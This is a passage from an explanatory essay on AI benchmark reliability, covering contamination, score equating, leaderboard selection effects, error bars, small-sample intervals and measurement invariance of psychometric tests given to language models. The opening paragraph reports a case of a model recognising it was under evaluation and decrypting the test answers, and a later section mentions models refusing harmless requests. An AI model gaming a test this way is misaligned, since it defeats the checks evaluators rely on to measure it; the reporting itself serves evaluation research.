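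Secrecy has drawbacks as well. Outsiders can't inspect a private test for bad questions, and inspection is how engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified. A private test also can't be kept fully secret from the developer of a closed model, because evaluators have to send the questions to the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers did not usually train on such questions, but could not check. Encrypting the answers, another common suggestion, is no longer reliable either. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model, while searching the web during a test, identified the test and decrypted the answers.

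The step that benchmark makers have mostly left out is equating, which converts scores on one form of an examination to the scale of another. The simplest method gives both forms to the same group. If the group's scores on form X have a mean of $\mu_X$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_X$, and those on form Y a mean of $\mu_Y$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_Y$, a score of x on form X corresponds to

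$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

on form Y. If the means are 70 and 64 and the standard deviations are 10 and 12, then 75 on X is worth 70 on Y. A candidate who gets 75 on one and 70 on the other has done equally well on both.

In May 2026 VentureBeat reported on DeepSWE, a new coding test on which GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, although Haiku had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. The article suggested that contamination may have inflated some mid-tier models' scores on older tests. A much harder test could produce the same result without contamination, so these scores alone are not enough to establish that the older tests were contaminated.

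Equating is difficult for language models because the group that takes both forms must not have seen either. GSM1k came closest to equating, using 14 human solvers and two old models, but so few people could not detect a small difference in difficulty, and the old models were too weak to provide much evidence about the harder problems. Epoch AI's capability index does a kind of equating by linking benchmarks through models that took several of them, but contamination in any of the linking benchmarks would distort the links.

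### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by applying the Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. Visitors keep asking new questions, which seems to protect it from contamination, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could still gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model in secret. The Arena let some companies do this and publish only the score they chose. Between January and March 2025, the group counted 27 private models from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

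To measure the effect, the group entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would be expected to differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is ordinary chance. A company that may keep the better score benefits from that chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

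How much a company gains from having many versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The figures can't both be right, since more versions should produce a larger gain.

Frequent testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When the group increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The model had not seen the test questions, so a search for matching text would not have detected this advantage.

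Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, limit the number of private versions, remove old models evenly, share out the votes more fairly and list the models it removes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper. The Arena's operators publicly rejected much of the criticism. They argued that submitting more models for testing does not treat other companies unfairly, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models that the public can't use.

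The second point is partly convincing, because a visitor to the leaderboard wants to know about models that are available. New votes after release would also remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck. A company that picks and releases the version people really prefer has earned its score. But Singh and colleagues noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the company sold. Readers also can't correct for the number of attempts without knowing it, as Salzberg argued in 1997 about tuning.

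### Where a claim still passes without a check

Developers must not train on the test, but they are not required to prove that they haven't. Some use tools to check for contamination and report the results, though they still decide what counts as suspicious. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), for example, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three sets of SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and excluding suspicious tasks from the headline scores.

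Most requests for fuller reporting on contamination have come from researchers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) makes the request in its title. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Neither proposal includes a penalty for noncompliance. Contamination now also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers reviewed about 100 critiques, lists contamination among the reasons for caution.

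Evaluators can enforce this remedy only where they control the questions, as on a private leaderboard or in a competition with a hidden test set. A company can still announce a score on a public benchmark without searching its training data, and readers will usually compare that score with its rivals' scores. Baidu had published ERNIE's base model, so outsiders could run it without limits on its output and found that it reproduced tests from memory. Outsiders can't run this check when a company sells access only to a finished chatbot.

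## 2024 to 2026: Error bars for language models

Outsiders seldom have the access needed to check a score for contamination, but any company can calculate error bars for its own models' scores from just the list of right and wrong answers. Even so, companies seldom reported error bars for question-and-answer scores when Miller, at Anthropic, published advice on them in November 2024. Most of the methods came from the social sciences and the literature on designing experiments. Miller hoped that researchers would see evaluations as experiments instead of "contests to produce the largest number".

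### Questions that come in groups

The ordinary standard error assumes that each question is a separate random draw. Reading tests violate this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, which also violates local independence in item response theory. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, violates the random-draw assumption by repeating the same 250 problems in ten languages. Related questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

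Social scientists correct for this with clustered standard errors, and Miller recommended the same correction:

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here n is the number of questions, and $D_c$ is a total for group c. To find it, the analyst subtracts the model's average score from its score on each question in the group and adds up the results. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. If the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong, they add up and the error grows. If every group has m questions and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the formula reduces to roughly

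$$SE_{clustered} = SE\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a model scores 85% on 100 passages with 10 questions each. The ordinary standard error, which treats the questions as independent, is 1.1 points. If scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is multiplied by √3.7, or 1.9, and becomes 2.2 points. The 1,000 questions then give about as much precision as 270 independent ones.

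Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic's models on three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Correcting for the grouping of questions by passage makes little difference on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, but it triples the standard error on DROP. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few to include confidence intervals. Miller thought the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta had ignored this grouping.

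### Several answers to one question

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The variance of a benchmark score therefore comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from chance in the answers. Asking each question K times divides the variance from the answers by K and leaves the variance from the choice of questions unchanged.

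In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Counting repeated answers to one question as separate questions, rather than as a group, makes the error bar too short.

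Some evaluators avoid the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Miller advised against this. At temperature zero the model always gives its likeliest answer, so it would always get right a true-or-false question that it otherwise gets right 60% of the time. In the example above, the model would then score either 0 or 1 on each question, and the variance from the choice of questions would triple.

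### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. Usually they answer the same ones and tend to find the same ones hard. With a correlation of r between their scores, the error is smaller:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 questions, treating the results as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.75 points for the gap. If their question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, accounting for it reduces the standard error to 1.24 points. The 2-point gap is then still only 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Speech researchers had already made this kind of paired comparison in 1989, when they counted only the recordings on which two systems disagreed.

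Outsiders can rarely do the paired calculation because it requires each model's answer to every question, and companies mostly publish totals. Miller therefore asked companies to report the differences, their standard errors and the correlations whenever they compare models.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Let V be the variance of the score difference on a single question, which is about 0.154 in the example above. The number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ in 80% of trials, with a 5% rate of false alarms, is

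$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,000 questions, or about 6,000 if the two models' answers are unrelated. A one-point gap takes four times as many. Few benchmarks are that large, which is a good reason to distrust one- and two-point leads in general.

Miller concluded that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, after a worked example in which detecting a three-point gap took 969. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its own assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should have been about 730. A thousand questions are still enough to detect a three-point gap, but too few for the smaller gaps that companies often advertise.

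### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

Since then, many of the most prestigious benchmarks have been smaller, because experts write the questions and are expensive to hire. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had about 300 problems. MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, has 75 tasks, and a single AIME exam has 15 questions.

Miller's intervals depend on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued that evaluations often have too few results for this approximation to hold. The problem is clearest with a perfect score. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though it could get the next question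 wrong. With 19 right answers, the interval extends past 100%.

They recommended two replacements. Edwin Wilson published the older one in 1927. It asks which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising, and with z = 1.96 and an observed score of p on n questions, the limits are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The other is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this after each answer. On 20 questions the three methods give these 95% intervals:

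| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5% to 97.5% | 58.4% to 91.9% | 58.1% to 91.8% |
| 19 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often each kind of interval contains the truth by simulating 80,000 benchmark results for models whose true accuracy they had set, and they repeated the simulation five times. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They did worse on smaller tests, where a model is more likely to get every question right or every question wrong, which gives an interval that has no width and misses the truth. On a 10-question test, if true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, all 11 possible scores are equally likely, so this happens in 2 of 11 results and coverage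 can't exceed 82%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, also did badly on small tests, while Wilson's intervals and the Bayesian ones stayed close to 95%.

The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated mostly strong or mostly weak models, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation. Wilson's interval doesn't assume any distribution of accuracies, so its success is more convincing. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that allowed for the groups had the right coverage at every size. But the simulated data again matched the method's assumptions, so it might do less well on real benchmarks.

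The dispute is narrower than the title suggests, because both sides accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately gave no exact number at which it becomes safe, but argued that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests. At 100 questions, the usual confidence interval is only about a tenth too narrow, whereas ignoring groups of related questions can make it two or three times too narrow. An evaluator with 1,000 questions about 100 passages should therefore account for the grouping by passage first.

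### Ten leaderboards and three checks

A leaderboard that averages over many tasks can also rank one model above another because of a single task, and an error bar on the average doesn't show this. Suppose model A beats model B by 11 points on one task out of ten and loses by one point on each of the other nine. A's average is 0.2 points higher, but most readers would be surprised to hear that A is the better model.

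Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, checked how common such cases are on ten public leaderboards. "State of the art" is the field's phrase for the best result so far, and at major AI conferences the share of papers using it in their abstracts is often above 30%. Oh took the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or 14 on the two for forecasting, and put every pair through three checks:

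- **Effect size.** The average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks has to be above 0.2.
- **Win rate.** The model with the better average has to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability.** Reversing the order has to take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks.

In the example of A and B, the effect size is 0.05, the win rate is 10%, and removing a single task reverses the order, so A fails all three.

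| Leaderboard | Tasks | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail stability | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (knowledge) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench (generated video) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
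| TabArena, regression (tables) | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Across all ten leaderboards, 52% of the 1,702 comparisons failed at least one check. The forecasting leaderboards differ only in how they score the same forecasts. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes much more weight, so one unusual dataset can decide the ranking. On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, which is where people claim a model is the best. Using only 7 of the 57 subjects gave about the same failure rate as using them all.

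The checks measure how evenly a lead is spread over the tasks, so a lead that fails one is not necessarily due to chance. On the forecasting leaderboard with squared errors, 65% of the pairs of models differed significantly on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two models across the tasks. At least 40% of the pairs must therefore have both differed significantly and failed a check. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, but when Oh varied them one at a time on HELM MMLU, the share of pairs failing at least one check stayed above 30%.

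One objection is that people choosing a model for practical work care only about which does best on average. Oh accepts that the average helps to find good models, but denies that it justifies a claim of general superiority. Someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score may get a model that is weak in chemistry. The average is the right number for a company whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks, even if one task accounts for most of the leading model's advantage. Few buyers have such a mix, and leaderboards could help the others by also reporting win rates, which would take little extra work.

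Oh also concedes that experienced researchers already know all this, and proposes changes in wording more than in method. An author could write "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the win rate. Conferences could ask reviewers whether a paper's claims match its numbers, as medical journals do with their reporting checklists.

### Software and official advice

Evaluators no longer have to program these methods themselves. The testing framework Inspect computes the standard error, and OpenAI's Evals framework uses the bootstrap. Wilson's interval is in SciPy, a standard scientific library for Python, and Bowyer and colleagues released a small library for their Bayesian intervals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, offers HiBayES for data with several layers, such as repeated attempts at tasks within different subjects. *Why Hierarchical Structure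 Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper that uses HiBayES, warns that methods which ignore these layers can find differences between models that aren't there. It adds that the statistical models it recommends "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice". *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the ICLR conference, likewise found that the tools exist but their adoption is uneven.

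Official bodies began to ask for error bars in 2026. In January, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

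A month later NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduced a second document, on the old question of whether a benchmark's questions are a sample or the whole population. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set, so evaluators have to state which accuracy they mean.

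NIST also tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, much as item response theory does. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its estimates of how difficult each question was for the language models were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned.

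In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the US, the UK and Japan, published joint advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with all results, and a power calculation where possible. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions to tune the prompts and settings and reporting the score on the rest, though a large benchmark needs a smaller tuning share. This split prevents the kind of overfitting that worried critics of reused test sets, but it makes the score less precise. For a model that scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark, reporting on only 100 of the questions raises the standard error from 1.8 points to 4.

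Error bars for language models are available in tools, and standards bodies ask for them, as NeurIPS already did in its checklist, but reporting them is voluntary.

### What the companies publish

No survey covers the companies' announcements, so the evidence here is a small sample: two releases from September 2026 and the examples from other publishers collected in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026). Arawjo also cites a review in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used statistical tests.

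| Publisher | Publication | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra announcement, 40 rows of results | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, 14 rows in the summary of capabilities | None in the summary, standard errors in the text for some benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind | Results of a mathematics system | Standard errors |
| Scale AI | Leaderboards | A range, without saying what kind |
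| Epoch AI | Interactive charts | Standard errors, labelled in two views |
| METR | Time horizons | Labelled 95% intervals |

Arawjo complains that most of the error bars that do appear extend one standard error either side, so they cover the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers take them as nearly certain to contain it. If two such bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, compared with about 0.006 for two 95% intervals that just touch.

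The two September releases show how much a missing error bar can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks done by typing commands, against 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its own models on that test. If Astra's error is similar, its 2.1-point lead is less than one standard error of the difference. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI lists Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so each is worth 0.9 points and the three scores are within half a task of each other.

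OpenAI adds that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning that it ran each test at several settings for how long the model reasons and kept the best result. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The best of the five scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average, almost as much as Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench. The best setting is reasonable to report because customers can choose the setting too, but the company should choose it using different questions from those it uses for the score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that Astra's system card did not always explain properly how OpenAI had run its tests.

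Anthropic's Fable 5.1 attempted each of the 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 fifteen times, for a total of 990 attempts, and Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts. If every attempt counts as a separate question, the ordinary formula gives standard errors of 1.6 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, almost exactly the errors Anthropic published. Anthropic may have calculated them this way, which Miller had warned against, but the match does not prove it. With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same task, Fable 5.1's error would be 3.6 points. The 1.6-point error would be adequate for a claim about these 66 tasks alone, but not for one about similar work in general. On a companion test of 70 scientific tasks, Anthropic reports errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, because a given model solves two thirds of them either nearly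 always or hardly ever.

Companies can fairly answer that many of the gaps between their models' scores are too wide for error bars to matter. On those 70 scientific tasks, OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra and 22.4% for its previous model, and no plausible interval would close that gap. Both companies also choose to compute intervals for some results. Anthropic's system card includes 95% intervals in its charts of the model's behavior in simulated conversations and of how positive or negative its tone is with real users, but not in the table comparing the model's abilities with a competitor's.

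## 2023 to 2026: Measurement invariance and human tests given to models

An error bar can't show whether a score of 85% means the same thing for a language model as for a student, or in Swahili as in English. Psychometricians treat this as a question of measurement invariance. It became pressing in 2023, when researchers were giving language models personality questionnaires and OpenAI published GPT-4's results on the SAT and other human exams alongside human candidates' scores.

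### Same factors, same loadings, same intercepts

Meredith's 1993 definition covers the whole distribution of scores. If X is the score, ξ the trait and g the test-taker's group, the test is invariant when

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

for every trait level and every group. F gives the proportion of test-takers at that trait level who score X or lower. Once a researcher knows someone's trait level, knowing the group should add nothing to the prediction of the score.

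Nobody can observe ξ directly, so psychologists check the condition through a measurement model. In the simplest one, the answer to item i is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i.$$

The intercept α is the typical answer of someone with an average level of the trait. The loading λ is the amount by which the answer rises with each unit of the trait, and ε covers all other influences. Researchers fit the model in each group and see how much of it matches:

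| Step | What has to match | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | Only the list of traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait is linked to other things, such as job performance |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average scores |

An item's loading is like the size of a thermometer's degree, and its intercept is like the position of the zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit degrees differ in size, so a rise of five degrees is a different change in temperature on each scale. Celsius and Kelvin degrees are the same size, so rises are comparable, but readings are not because the zeros differ. Suppose the questionnaire item "I am talkative" has a loading of 0.6 in two groups, but an intercept of 3.0 in one and 3.5 in the other. Two equally extraverted groups will then differ by half a point on average on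 that item, and a researcher may report a difference in personality that doesn't exist.

Lin (2026) applies these steps to AI in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Comparing averages between people and models requires matching intercepts as well as matching factors and loadings. For graded answers, the intercept requirement is replaced by the requirement that both kinds of respondent move from "agree" to "strongly agree" at the same trait level. These requirements may also apply when researchers compare several models, but not when they only describe one.

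### Checking one item at a time

Examiners usually look for differential item functioning (DIF) in individual questions. A common method comes from Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, who devised it in 1959 for medical studies. The examiner sorts candidates into bands by total score and compares the groups only within each band. Suppose two groups of 100 candidates answer one item as follows:

| Band | Group A, right / wrong | Group B, right / wrong |
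|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 |
| High scorers | 40 / 10 | 30 / 20 |

The common odds ratio weights each band by its size, which is 100 in both:

$$\frac{\frac{20\times40}{100}+\frac{40\times20}{100}}{\frac{30\times10}{100}+\frac{10\times30}{100}} = \frac{16}{6} \approx 2.67$$

Among candidates of similar ability, the odds of a right answer are therefore 2.67 times as high in group A. The Educational Testing Service counts a ratio above about 1.9 as large if the sample is big enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

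Comparing test-takers of similar ability prevents a fair item from being mistaken for a biased one. Suppose that in both groups 40% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers get an item right, but half of group A and only a fifth of group B are high scorers. Then 60% of group A and 48% of group B will answer correctly, even though people with similar scores do equally well on the item in both groups.

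### The Big Five

The best-known personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave two of these questionnaires to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

They used a 50-item questionnaire to measure how far each model tended to agree with statements whatever their content. Some items are reversed, so an extravert should agree with "I am extraverted" and disagree with "I am introverted". They flipped the scores of the reversed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent scores about zero, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. The average among 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online was close to zero. GPT-4 scored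 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. A bias as large as that of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 would be very unusual in a person (p < 0.005), but GPT-4's was larger than that of 89% of people, which is not statistically significant.

For the other questionnaire, the 60-item BFI-2, the group needed variation between respondents, so they had each model answer 100 times, in some settings while playing characters with short descriptions such as "I love to hike". Human answers fall into five clear blocks of items, one for each trait. No model produced these blocks in any setting, so the questionnaire failed even at the configural step. This result is less firm than the agreement bias, because 100 respondents are few for 60 items and a model playing characters is an odd substitute for a sample of people.

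In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues work through one item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on openness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so openness explained 36% of the variation for people and 6% for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items, so the group had to leave those items out.

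They also explain why a model's average scores can look human anyway. Human averages on this questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that answers 4 to every item scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, so it averages 3 on scales with equal numbers of each. A study is therefore likely to find "human-like" averages even if the model ignores what the items say.

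### Newer models and richer descriptions

Later studies gave models much more information. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built digital twins by showing a model a real person's earlier survey answers and asking it to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. They then grouped the questionnaire items by how strongly the answers correlated, once for the people and once for the twins.

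Gemma 4, one of the four models, reproduced the five groups found in the human answers regardless of how much it was told about the person. The other three did so only in some conditions, and usually matched the human pattern only partly. But no comparison between people and twins passed the next step, equal loadings, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. In a second dataset even the human answers did not form five clean groups, so a model's failure to form them is weaker evidence against it than the difference in loadings is.

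In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models imitated Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires about their work. The main comparison used 100 of the 263 survey respondents. For 10 of the models, the loadings on a work engagement scale resembled the human loadings no more than if the items had been in random order. The other 27 models did better, but this test is too easy to show invariance. Overall, the best model's answers were about as close to the human ones as those of an ordinary statistical model fitted to other employees.

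A different design treats each model as one respondent and studies the differences between models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension, which they named the Pinocchio dimension, explained 47.1% of the differences in scores between models. It was strongly related to tests as varied as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. Human raters judged the content of 289 of the items. Models at one end of the dimension were readier to endorse statements about feelings and inner life, while models at the other end favoured statements that sound socially desirable.

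A researcher who interpreted each questionnaire by its title would report dozens of personality differences between two models when there may be mainly one, which none of the questionnaires was written to measure. The 47.1% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the group scored each questionnaire by the main dimension in the models' own answers instead of its published key. That would tend to make the questionnaires look more alike.

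### Do the scores predict what a model does?

A questionnaire could fail to reproduce the human factor structure in models and still be useful if its scores predicted their behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 17 models established scales for sexism, racism and morality, each matched with a practical task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving, and for morality they gave advice on dilemmas.

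The scales correlated with each other as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.47, though with only 17 models the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.78. Scale scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour on the matching tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The answers also changed with the order of the options. When the group reversed that order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale.

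These failures might only mean that the questions on human scales don't suit models. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

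The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-form replies from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Raters agreed most about guardedness, but its correlation with the models' own answers was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Only verbosity had a moderate correlation, 0.40, and its interval included zero.

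The correlations for single qualities are imprecise with 25 models, but their low average makes it unlikely that choosing better traits would make self-description work in general. Tests of what models do might still work better, but these results don't settle that.

### One benchmark in eleven languages

Capability tests have right answers, so agreement bias is not a problem, but invariance still matters when a benchmark exists in several languages. Researchers can check for it with item response theory (IRT), which estimates each item's difficulty separately in each language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using about 100 models of fewer than 20 billion parameters. They tested the models on MGSM's 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and on a translated MMLU with 400 questions in each of seven languages.

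The order of difficulty carried over fairly well between languages. For the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.19 for discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. Someone who shortens a test by picking the most informative English questions may therefore get a poor short test in Japanese.

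The team then looked for DIF between English and each other language. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages as anchors to align the two difficulty scales. They then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder in the other language than in English.

With the steadiest quarter of the items set aside as anchors, on average 48.3% of the remaining mathematics problems and 31.8% of the remaining MMLU questions had significant DIF. If none of the anchors has DIF, about 36% of all 250 mathematics problems do. On MMLU, the share was 21% for Spanish and 69% for Swahili. Among the items with DIF, the typical shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

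DIF of this kind does little harm to a ranking within one language, since all the models answer the same Swahili questions. But it makes the gap between a model's English and Swahili scores a less reliable measure of how well the model knows Swahili, because part of the gap may come from the translation. International school assessments such as PISA have the same problem, and their organisers screen translated questions and remove those whose difficulty has shifted. Dhar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers do the same or retranslate the faulty items.

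Invariance can also fail between models tested in the same language. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training that raises a model's law score by ten points adds about 1.3 points to its overall score, while the same gain in chemistry adds 0.2. Few people would accept that the law training raises general intelligence six times as much as the chemistry training.

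### What would count as a matched group?

One sound objection to these tests is that a model has no obvious reason to share human factors, so a missing Big Five structure doesn't prove that its behaviour has no structure. Sühr and colleagues accept this and want researchers to look for the dimensions along which models do differ. Lin proposes naming these dimensions after the behaviour, for instance "response-organization tendency" instead of conscientiousness, until someone shows that the human trait applies.

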